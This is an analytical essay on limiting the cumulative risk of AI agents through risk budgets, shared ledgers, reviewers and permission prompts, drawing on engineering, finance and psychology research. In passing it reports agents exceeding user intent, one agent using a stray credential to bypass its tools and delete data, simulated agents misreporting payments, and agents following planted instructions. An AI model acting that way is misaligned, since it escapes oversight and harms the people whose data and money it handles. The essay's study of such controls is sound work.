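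A threshold for each encounter doesn't limit the total risk over a year. An operator with ten encounters a year, each with a collision risk just below 1 in 10,000, would have about a 0.1% chance of a collision. With 10,000 such encounters, the chance would be about 63%. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the larger operator would need to move its satellites whenever the risk exceeded about 1 in a million. Even under SpaceX's stricter threshold, a million encounters at 1 in 10 million each would add up to 0.1 expected collisions.

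Moving more often uses more propellant, and other operators must allow for each change in the satellite's path. The right threshold depends on these effects as well as on the number of encounters.

### Counting failures or predicting them

If the company gave the record-deleting agent an ordinary error budget with a 99.9% success target, the agent could make 1,000 wrong deletions in a million, at a cost of $1 billion. At its usual failure probability of 1 in 100,000, it would make about ten wrong deletions and lose $10 million while using 1% of the budget.

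A stricter target would allow fewer failures, but it would not help a firm that could not survive even one. An error budget that counts only past disasters cannot limit the chance of the first one, and such a firm's budget would still be unspent when a deletion bankrupted it.

Counting failures works well when they are frequent and the company can recover from each. A website that fails 1,000 requests a month gives engineers enough data to notice a slight increase quickly. They don't need a model of everything that could go wrong, and if they have underestimated the danger, they will find out from the count and can correct their estimate.

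Google treats some failures as worse than others, even when they produce the same number of errors. In its example, a contacts application could either sometimes fail to load profile pictures or show a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, Google would consider it right to take the whole service down while engineers fixed the problem, deliberately spending its availability budget to stop a worse kind of loss.

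Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products can now cause losses that must never occur, for which the error budget is zero. Their examples include privacy breaches and data loss, which a wrong deletion causes.

A budget for predicted risk gives an agent a usable limit. Under the 1% yearly ceiling used earlier, the agent can make 1,000 deletions and then has to stop, even if none has failed. A target of zero failures can't serve as the limit because every deletion has some chance of failure, so an agent that allowed no risk would have to stop working.

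The disadvantage is that the budget provides no way to detect a wrong prediction. If the true failure probability were 1 in 10,000 per deletion, those 1,000 deletions would carry a 9.5% risk instead of 1%, but the year would probably still pass without a failure and engineers wouldn't notice the error.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not recommend a numerical budget for these losses. Google has adopted methods developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, that aim to keep a system out of hazard states, which are conditions that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough. A system can stay in a hazard state for weeks before a loss occurs, which gives engineers time to correct the problem.

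A Google program reduced the computing resources reserved for a service if the service seemed not to need them. In 2021 the program received wrong data about a critical service and calculated a reservation far below what the service was using. Google's system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. An error budget would not have shown the danger during those weeks because no user had yet experienced a failure.

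For the record-deleting agent, a hazard state might be the lack of a working backup. The company can test for this every day without losing any records, and can stop deletions until the backup works again. Neither step requires a precise estimate of p. But this method only covers hazards the company has thought of, and a large fleet may still need a limit on the risk that remains when every check passes.

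The company can also use an error budget for harmless near misses and a predicted budget for losses. In the earlier example, the agent selected the wrong record about once in 1,000 deletions, and a reviewer caught 99% of these errors. At 1,000 deletions a day, the company would expect about 28 wrong selections in four weeks and might set an error budget of 40. If an update made the agent ten times worse, the company would see about ten wrong selections on the first day instead of one. It could stop the agent that evening, when the chance that the agent had already caused a loss was still below 10%. If the company counted only losses, it would have an even chance of seeing none in the first week, and the first one would cost $1 million.

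A fault that misled both the agent and the reviewer would not count against the error budget, so the company would still need to set aside part of its predicted budget for such failures.

### How risk budgets go wrong

A numerical limit can make an estimate seem more exact than it is. The seven-day pump repair added 1.9 in a million to the probability of core damage. If the model could be wrong by a factor of three, the true addition could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.8 in a million. Normal controls are enough at the lower figure, but extra precautions are needed at the higher one. The plant has to choose between them even though its model isn't precise enough to determine which is needed.

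The FAA made some allowance for this in 2016, when it began stating its public casualty limit to one significant digit. With ordinary rounding, an estimate of 1.4 in 10,000 would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. This avoids arguments over whether 1.01 is worse than 0.99, but it only moves the cutoff from 1 to 1.5.

Poor data can make a danger look smaller. Suppose two satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres appear to be heading straight for each other. If the typical error in their relative position is 50 metres in each direction across their path, the calculated chance of a collision is about 0.5%, and the operator should move one. If the error is 10 kilometres, the calculated chance falls to about 1 in 8 million, because the satellites could be almost anywhere within a large area. That is below SpaceX's threshold, so a satellite following that threshold would stay on course. A company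 could similarly underestimate a risk if it didn't know which kind of record its agent was deleting and used an average failure rate across many kinds. A limit on predicted risk should therefore come with a minimum standard for the data behind the prediction.

Another weakness is that people can divide a risk into parts that are each within the limit. The pump repair needed extra precautions as a seven-day job, but it would need none as two jobs of three and a half days, although the total risk would be the same. Similarly, a GitLab customer who relies on features from five groups could experience up to 100 minutes of failures in 28 days while each group stayed within its 20-minute budget.

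Firms can divide risk unintentionally. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, criticises firms in its *Market Access Rule* for relying on several control systems without considering their combined effect. If a client had a $10 million limit on each of five systems, it could put $50 million at risk without exceeding any limit. The SEC's staff had already warned that brokers would have to coordinate such systems.

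The remedy is to set the total risk limit first and then divide it among types of action, as with the small risks that an agent ignores. A firm with a 1% yearly limit could assign 0.6% to deletions, 0.3% to payments and 0.1% to everything else. The nuclear industry has moved in this direction for some repairs. Plants that use its programme for calculating how long equipment may stay out of service must also review the risk accumulated over many jobs.

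Total risk is harder to control when several organisations contribute to it. A launch company can count its own flights, but only a regulator could limit the combined risk from every company's flights. The regulator would then have to decide which company should give up a launch.

Murphy identifies a related fault in error budgets, which count one 100-minute outage the same as 100 one-minute outages, although customers may react very differently. A budget measured in total dollars would likewise count 100 recoverable mistakes costing $10,000 each the same as a single $1 million loss, so the company also needs the limit described earlier on any single loss.

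People may also treat a limit as an amount they are entitled to use. For error budgets, this is partly intentional. Google regards the reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, and Treynor Sloss said the company would ideally use the entire budget to launch things quickly. Unused downtime has no value if a little more risk would have brought customers a useful feature sooner.

By contrast, an agent shouldn't use up a budget for catastrophes just because some of it is left. Suppose that by December the record-deleting agent has made only 600 of its 1,000 permitted deletions, and deleting more would save just $5 per record. The other 400 deletions would save the company $2,000 but cost it $4,000 in expected losses, so the agent should stop at 600.

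Pressure to raise the limit is another problem. Hilton and colleagues warn against enlarging an error budget by 50% every period on the grounds that users don't really care. Six such increases would turn a budget of 43 minutes a month into more than eight hours. They accept a looser target if the data supports it, and suggest that a service that keeps using 50 to 60 minutes might move from 99.9% to 99.5%. That would allow 216 minutes, about four times what the service was using, so the team would be under hardly any pressure.

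FINRA found a comparable problem at some brokers, which had no adequate procedures for approving changes to a limit during the day or for reversing temporary increases. A limit offers little protection if anyone can raise it when it becomes inconvenient. An increase should therefore be approved by someone other than the person whose work the limit has stopped, and it should expire automatically.

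## How can a running risk budget be enforced on AI agents?

A risk budget limits total risk, but AI agents are usually controlled one action at a time. Claude Code, for example, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but the habit of approving carries over to the harmful ones.

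Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment and showed each one a single permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An AI classifier that checks actions before they run blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this classifier the default for most subscribers, though it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

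The reviewer did slightly worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

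Even a reviewer that never tires only lowers p, the chance of failure per action. Over 100,000 deletions, the record-deleting agent has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A reviewer that caught 13.6% of failures would reduce this to 58%, and one that caught 89% would reduce it to 10%. With the better reviewer, the chance would still rise to 28% by 300,000 deletions. Both reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of this agent's failures, because deleting a needed record looks just like deleting an expired one.

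Claude Code keeps a running count of blocked actions and goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. But the remaining risk comes from the actions its reviewer allowed, which this count leaves out. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless deletions.

### Dividing one limit among many steps

Engineers who plan vehicle routes limit total risk with chance-constrained planning, the approach described earlier for spacecraft. It searches for the best plan whose chance of failure stays within a set limit. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) uses the union bound to split the limit for a whole mission into a smaller limit for each step.

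Ono and Williams call choosing these smaller limits "risk allocation". Their example is a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. A good driver stays well away from the wall on the straights and passes close to it only at corners, where doing so saves time.

Their algorithm starts with equal shares and plans a route. It then moves some of the unused risk from steps that did not need their full share to the steps that did, and plans again. Suppose a firm divides its 1% yearly limit equally among four agents. One deletes old logs and uses only 0.05% of its 0.25%, while the other three, including the record-deleting agent, use their full shares. If the algorithm divides half of the unused risk equally among those three, each gains 0.033 percentage points, which raises the record-deleting agent's allowance from 250 deletions to 283. Further rounds bring it to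 316, and the total never exceeds 1%.

No round makes the plan worse, but the algorithm may not find the best plan. In this example it divides the spare risk equally, even if one agent could do far more with it. A firm that knows the benefit of each action can do better if it ranks actions by benefit per unit of risk, as described earlier.

One plan can also have separate risk limits for different failures. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes passengers of a small automated aircraft who accept a 1% chance of missing the scenic part of their route or failing to arrive as planned, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. A company could likewise tolerate a fairly high chance that a clean-up job finishes late, but only a much lower chance that it destroys needed records.

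Control engineers still divide risk this way, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). The survey *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that the result can be quite conservative when failures are correlated or the shares are badly chosen. Dividing risk is also harder for AI agents because an agent chooses its actions as it goes and, unlike a route planner, doesn't know how many steps lie ahead. Other agents may also be drawing on the same limit. The company therefore needs to keep a running balance of the risk that remains.

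### A shared ledger for losses that cannot be undone

*The Irreversibility Budget*, published in September 2026, proposes a ledger of this kind. Its main example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that limit, but a price alert from a supplier can give them all a reason to buy at once.

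The ledger charges each action for its residual loss. Nobody knows this amount in advance, so the ledger uses a high percentile of the possible losses. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but one order in 20 loses more than 52%. The charge is therefore 52% of the order's value. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss on an order that size is $3,750.

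Each charge goes through up to three steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before the agent acts, the software checks the balances of the agent, its workflow and the company. If the charge would take any of them over its limit, the software denies the action. Otherwise it sets the amount aside in all three at once, so that two agents cannot spend the same money.
2. **Confirm.** When the action goes through, the reserved amount counts as spent.
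3. **Cancel.** If the action does not go ahead, or the company successfully reverses it, the software returns the charge.

A separate service, not the agent, sets how much of the risk budget each action uses, based on the tool and the request. If the service can't identify an action, it deducts the amount for the riskiest type that the action might be.

The researchers ran the simulation 300 times. With only per-action limits, the 50 agents exceeded the company's tolerance in every run, reaching 2.4 times the tolerance on average, although every order was within the rules. With the same limits, a fleet of 10 agents stayed within the tolerance, while 200 agents reached 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 reached 48 times. With the ledger, the fleet stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs and typically used about 48% of it, which is roughly the ratio of the average loss on an order (25%)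 to the charge (52%).

A circuit breaker that stopped the fleet once actual losses reached the limit performed worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker registered them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it registered them 50 time steps late.

The ledger protected the company but also held back some useful work. It allowed all the routine orders placed before the price alert, but only 14% of the orders in the rush. Once the budget was used up, later orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but the fleet then exceeded the tolerance in a third of the runs.

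These results depend on correct charges, which the researchers built into the simulation. When they halved the charges, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Quadrupling the charges was safe, but only 5% of the proposed spending went through. When dishonest agents misreported final payments as refundable, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

A shared trigger had a similar effect. When the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. Raising the prices during the rush helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a rush of 50, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than no detection.

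To test whether real agents act together like this, the researchers analysed 38,452 runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of tool calls had an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Which of these effects occurred depended much more on the task than on the run. When agents with different jobs read the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them produced the same outside effect.

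The second finding is the stronger evidence. Agents given the same task should often take the same action, because the task has a right answer. Correlated actions are therefore likely, but this doesn't show how often they lead to correlated losses.

### What should the ledger charge for one deletion?

The purchasing agents lose something on nearly every order, so the 95th percentile of the loss is a reasonable amount to charge for each one. The record-deleting agent loses $1 million in one deletion out of 100,000 and nothing in the rest, an average of $10 per deletion. Its loss is zero at every percentile up to the 99.999th, so a ledger that used the 95th would charge nothing and allow unlimited deletions. Above the 99.999th percentile, the charge would be $1 million, and a $250,000 budget would not cover even one deletion.

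Banks call a percentile of the loss value at risk. Its weakness here is that it can be zero for each action but large for all of them together. The 95th-percentile loss on 5,129 independent deletions is zero, but on 5,130 it is $1 million, because the chance of at least one failure has just passed 5%. A ledger that added up the value at risk of each deletion would still show zero.

Expected loss and expected shortfall both avoid this. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. For a loss L with a probability p below 5%, it is pL/0.05, or 20 times the expected loss. The table compares four actions that each cost $10 on average.

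| Possible loss from one action | Expected loss | 95th percentile | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 10 chance of $100 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of $100,000 | $10 | $0 | $200 |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 million | $10 | $0 | $200 |

Expected shortfall puts more weight on rare losses than on routine costs. The separate charges can also be added safely, because their sum is never less than the expected shortfall of the whole series, however the failures depend on each other. The ledger's designers note this advantage and say their design does not depend on value at risk.

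For the record-deleting agent, though, both measures allow 1,000 deletions a year if the chance of a $1 million loss is limited to 1% a year. That limit gives a budget of $10,000 in expected losses or $200,000 in expected shortfall. Over longer series, adding up each deletion's expected shortfall greatly overstates the combined shortfall. For 100,000 independent deletions, the sum is $20 million, while the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $3.5 million.

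Neither measure distinguishes between the last two rows of the table, although a firm might survive a $100,000 loss but not a $1 million one. Both can also miss the risk from a shared trigger. If 1,000 agents each make one deletion, the expected shortfall is $200,000 whether they fail independently or all at once. The difference appears only further into the tail. In the worst 0.01% of cases, the average loss is about $1.5 million with independent failures and $100 million with a shared trigger.

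The simplest workable approach is therefore to charge each action's expected loss to the budget and separately cap the loss that any one trigger could cause. The charge should use the average of the plausible values of p. Estimates of p can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and charges that were too low by a factor of two were enough to cause problems in the simulated fleet.

### One budget across a workflow

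*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) sets a single risk budget of 20 points for all the steps of one task. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible outputs, scores each for risk and averages the worst 11, with slightly more weight on the very worst. This average is close to an expected shortfall. The system then compares it with what remains of the budget.

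If the result is below the remaining budget, the system takes the step and subtracts the result from the budget. If the two are equal, it takes the step and then ends the task. If the result is higher, it rejects the step and looks for another. After several failed attempts, such as three, it gives a safe standard reply and stops.

The points come from hand-written rules and a language model's judgement, and don't include an estimate of how often an action fails. An ordinary irreversible deletion uses about 13 points under the rules alone. A second one would exceed the budget, whether the chance of failure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Generating 200 outputs would not reveal the difference either, since a 1 in 100,000 failure would appear in only about 0.2% of samples of that size.

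The three benchmarks in the study mostly test whether the agent resists attackers' attempts to misdirect it, behaves safely, and still completes ordinary tasks. On one of them, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, direct attacks succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and 48% with the system. Performance on ordinary tasks did not suffer. Removing the shared budget raised the attackers' success rate to 81%, so the budget provided much of the protection. The system used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

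The results are good evidence that a shared budget helps against common, deliberate attacks, but they provide almost no evidence about rare accidents. An attack that succeeds in nearly half of all tests is a very different problem from an accident that happens once in 100,000 actions. The budget also resets with every task, so it does not limit the combined risk of 10,000 tasks.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) predicts danger instead of adding it up. Its monitor learns from recorded runs how an agent moves between situations, such as "stove on, robot in the kitchen" and "stove on, robot elsewhere". It steps in when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. With household robots, this reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robots still completed 80% as many tasks as before.

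Such a monitor has little data on very rare failures, so its estimate of their probability would depend on a small constant that the developer chooses. The monitor uses this constant as the weight for possible events that never occurred in the recordings. After 10,000 safe deletions, a constant of 1 would put the chance of failure at about 1 in 10,000, and a constant of 0.1 would put it at about 1 in 100,000.

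### Prices borrowed from insurance

Chen assigns each action a toll, which works like an insurance premium. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of a harmless substitute fixed in advance. For a deletion, the substitute is to log the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The software calculates the toll, sets that amount aside from the reserve and issues a permit tied to the current state of the database. If the database changes before the agent uses the permit, the software has to recalculate the toll.

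Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, supplies the mathematics. The preferred risk measure makes large losses count for more than their share by taking exponentials. For a loss L with probability p it is:

(1/γ) ln(1 + p(e^(γL) − 1))

A higher γ means more caution. With γ at 5 per million dollars, a deletion with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million costs about $295, and an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 costs about $13. The formula gives them different costs even though their expected loss and expected shortfall are the same.

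It also gives the same price however many stages the calculation has, unlike expected shortfall. Suppose a failure requires the agent to select a wrong record (a 1 in 1,000 chance) and a reviewer to overlook it (1 in 100). Calculated in one stage, the expected shortfall is $200. Calculated in two stages, it is $4,000. The first stage finds the expected shortfall once the agent has selected the wrong record, which is $200,000, and the second finds the expected shortfall of a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing that amount. Chen warns against using a series of such one-step calculations to control an agent.

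But the price is very sensitive to γ. A deletion costs $17 when γ is 1 per million dollars and nearly $20,000 when γ is 10 per million. Charging for each deletion separately also understates the risk when failures can coincide. At the middle setting, 1,000 deletions would cost $295,000 in total, but if a shared trigger could make them all fail together, the formula would price their joint risk at about $998 million.

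Chen proves that if the amount deducted for each action is never less than its true toll, the true tolls of the permitted actions cannot add up to more than the starting budget. Chen points out that this accounting result does not show that tolls make an agent safer, since an agent without enough budget left for one action may turn to a worse one.

*Insuring Every Action* adds a guarantee that the reserves will cover the losses. It divides an allowed chance of error, say 5%, equally among the actions, and the probability that an action's loss exceeds its reserve must be no greater than that action's share. This guarantee can mean little when losses are rare, as with the record-deleting agent. Over 5,000 deletions, each share is 1 in 100,000, which equals the chance that a deletion fails, so a reserve of zero is enough. With one more deletion, the share falls just below the chance of failure,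 and every deletion needs a reserve of $1 million.

Chen also found that an early version of the rules required no reserve for small payments. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 units blocked it, but ten $50 coupons needed no reserve and paid out the same amount. The revised rules require 1.5 units for every dollar above $50 in the customer's running total, so the ten coupons also need 675 units. The software must calculate the reserve for the whole set before issuing any coupons, because if it checked them one by one, it would still issue seven before the budget stopped it.

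In a test with a real database, three language models tried to clean up a table that looked unused but was still needed, or to delete outdated rows. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented every loss in all 30 runs, because every harmful action would have exceeded the budget. With 6,500 units, enough to delete the table, two models deleted it in all five of their runs and the third in two of five. The budget mostly blocked or allowed harmful actions outright rather than rationing risk, and five runs per combination were too few to measure a rare failure.

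### Who sets the budget, and what happens when it runs out?

The principal should set the total risk budget because it bears the losses. It can then give each workflow a smaller budget, so that one faulty agent doesn't use up the total. In the purchasing simulation, a runaway workflow left a neighbouring workflow able to do only 48% of its work. That rose to 89% when the company capped each workflow at 60% of the total budget.

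How often the budget refills matters as much as its size. A 1% budget that lasts a year allows the record-deleting agent 1,000 deletions. If the same budget refilled every month, the agent could make 12,000 deletions a year, with an 11% chance of at least one failure. A shorter-term limit can still be useful alongside the yearly one, to cap how fast the fleet uses its budget.

The ledger should not return the charge for a deletion that turns out well. Otherwise it would limit only how many deletions could await a result at once, and the agent could keep deleting indefinitely. Chen's system does not return the charge, and records the gap between charges and actual losses only as data for setting later charges. The purchasing ledger returns a charge only for actions that did not happen or that the company reversed. If a tested backup makes a deletion recoverable, the charge should be lower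 from the start.

When the budget is used up, only the actions that draw on it need to stop. The record-deleting agent can keep reading records, listing candidates for deletion and preparing work for the next period. A person can review urgent deletions, and any approvals should count against a separate, recorded allowance. In the simulation, an authority that could approve up to 50 extra orders in each period restored 93% of the work after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure.

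When the budget runs out, the person asked to approve further deletions should see them in one list, with the total risk and the reason the budget ran out. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Individual requests would also go to people who may already have clicked through dozens of them, and by that stage Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

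A ledger can count only the actions that pass through it. The PocketOS agent used a stray access token to send its delete command straight to the cloud provider, so a ledger attached to the agent's usual tools would have missed it. The company has to keep such credentials where the agent can't access them and give them only to the program that carries out approved actions. If the ledger is unavailable, that program should hold irreversible actions until the ledger is working again.

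## How well do people and current AI models judge accumulated risk?

Even with a ledger, a person has to set the budget, and the agent has to decide when to ask, check or make a backup. Both will choose badly if they misjudge how a small risk grows with repetition. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge this growth. The research on AI models is newer, and most of it concerns single gambles rather than long series.

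### When people read the odds

*Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined why so many American motorists didn't wear seat belts. A fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips. A disabling injury happened about once in 100,000 trips, the same odds as the record-deleting agent's failures. Ignoring such odds may seem reasonable for one trip. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed rises to about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about 33%. People who considered the lifetime figures responded more favourably to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. However, the comparison measured only attitudes, and people who approve of seat belts don't always wear them.

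An experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973 suggests why people so easily judge risk one trip at a time. Participants chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, and put each marble back before the next draw. Most preferred betting on a single red draw from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance) to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). Most also preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red to the 50% bet, although the chance of seven reds is only 48%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it far enough, and the adjustment needed is very large for someone who starts from 1 in 100,000.

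More recent work finds that people err in different directions when they judge accumulated risk. De La Maza and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, asked people to judge the chance of at least one flood over many years. The answers fell into two groups, which an overall average would have hidden. One group severely underestimated the risk, and the other moderately overestimated it. People who underestimated the risk also took more risks when choosing insurance.

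Stating the cumulative probability is an easy remedy. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage, and De La Maza and colleagues found that such figures improved people's judgements and choices. In *Broad bracketing for low probability events* (2020), Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested whether the effect wears off once people have made the same decision repeatedly and seen the results. The effect lasted in all six experiments, though people became less sensitive to the size of the probability when the period was very long.

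A manager approving 10,000 deletions should see both the 1 in 100,000 chance that each one fails and the 9.5% chance that at least one fails. But a cumulative figure can scare someone out of a good decision, such as approving 300,000 deletions that save $20 each but carry a 95% chance of at least one failure. The manager also needs to see the expected gain and the cost of a failure alongside these probabilities.

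### When people learn from outcomes

People tend to give rare events too much weight when they are told the odds, and too little when they learn the odds from repeated outcomes. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, repeated a standard experiment with 110 people. Each participant chose between two options 100 times, without knowing the odds, and saw what both options had paid after every choice. In one version, the safe option always paid nothing, while the risky one paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People took the risky option 71% of the time. In a second version, the risky option lost 1 point 90% of the time and paid 10 points otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1 points. People took it only 28% of the time.

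These participants would have seen the rare outcome about ten times in 100 rounds, so they hadn't simply missed it. The problem is worse with deletions, because most people would never see a failure. After 10,000 deletions, there is a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case months of experience would make dry runs seem like a waste of time.

Experience doesn't always make choices worse. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 360 people who either read the odds or saw a list of past outcomes. Those who saw outcomes chose more like someone maximising their average payoff. But the lists held only 20 or 100 results, too few to convey a probability of 1 in 100,000.

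### How a warning becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can learn the wrong lesson from safe outcomes. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, so they studied the problem and judged it an acceptable risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they extended the limits of what they would accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers followed official procedures and didn't knowingly gamble with lives, but each decision made the next one look routine.

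The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe flights before the accident were too few to show which estimates were right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, a run that long would be 79% likely.

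The engineers did have the damaged seals, which were near misses. A company may reasonably relax a little as its run of clean deletions grows, but a near miss is evidence that a failure is more likely than anyone thought. If a reviewer keeps removing wrong records from the agent's lists and the staff conclude that "the reviewer always catches them", they are counting warnings as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

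Vaughan studied one disaster, knowing how it ended, so her evidence can't show how often accepted deviations lead to disaster. The experiments make the mechanism more believable. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which may be a similar effect, although boredom would explain it equally well.

### How models choose between stated gambles

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes of nine recent models and compared several generations of older ones. In the basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which varies from 5 to 15. The amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount is its certainty equivalent, the value it places on the gamble. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at about 9.3, and GPT-5.6 at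 9.5. A result of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rise in steps of one token.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models have become more consistent because they increasingly just calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices for itself, for a human and for another AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the leading models. It valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a human, and was strongly risk-averse in six of the realistic scenarios.

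Opus 5 was also the least stable of four leading models. When it answered the same question repeatedly, its certainty equivalent varied with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the other three. Its answers also shifted by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but the figures it cites measure spread, so larger numbers mean less stability.

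Both models also became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. On gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral and Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value for certainty. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up about 8% and Opus 5 about 15%. A company that tests an agent on low-value records could therefore find that the agent treats risk differently when it handles valuable ones.

These results don't show how a model treats a rare disaster, because every gamble in the benchmark has even odds. Suppose two choosers both value the coin toss at 8.4 tokens. The first follows Buchak's theory with r(x) = x^1.25, which raises the weight of a rare loss by a quarter. It would pay $12.50 to avoid the risk of one deletion. The second weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people do, which greatly inflates small chances. It would pay about $355, assuming it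 values money in proportion to the amount. The first would therefore go ahead with a deletion that saves $20 and the second would refuse, although the benchmark would score them the same. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing very unlikely, extreme outcomes.

Other studies agree that many models choose roughly according to expected value when they are told the odds. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worse. Loss aversion, the human tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain, was weak and inconsistent. The weaker models were much less reliable. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time when it was worse on average.

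A model may also act dangerously because it misjudges the risk, not because it is willing to accept it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two by asking six models and 100 people to rate the risk of a situation before deciding what to do. The tasks were steering a drone, ranking patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money, so the case for a general "risk attitude" is weaker than the title suggests. The method is still useful because a company would correct an agent that underestimates cumulative risk differently from one that estimates it well and goes ahead anyway.

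### How models learn from results

A working agent is rarely told the odds, but it may have a log of past outcomes. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models the same choices as their human participants, either with stated odds or with a history of outcomes. The leading models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, chose much like a payoff maximiser in both cases, though somewhat less so when they saw only a history. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose very differently in the two cases, as did most of the smaller open models, including those trained to reason.

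Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the choice with the higher average payoff. A longer mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement, particularly in conversational models.

Reading a history perfectly wouldn't help the record-deleting agent. A log of 100 deletions would show no failures 99.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the observed failure rate would be about 1 in 100, which is a thousand times too high. The agent would need to combine the log with what it knew about the system, but the experiment gave the models only a history.

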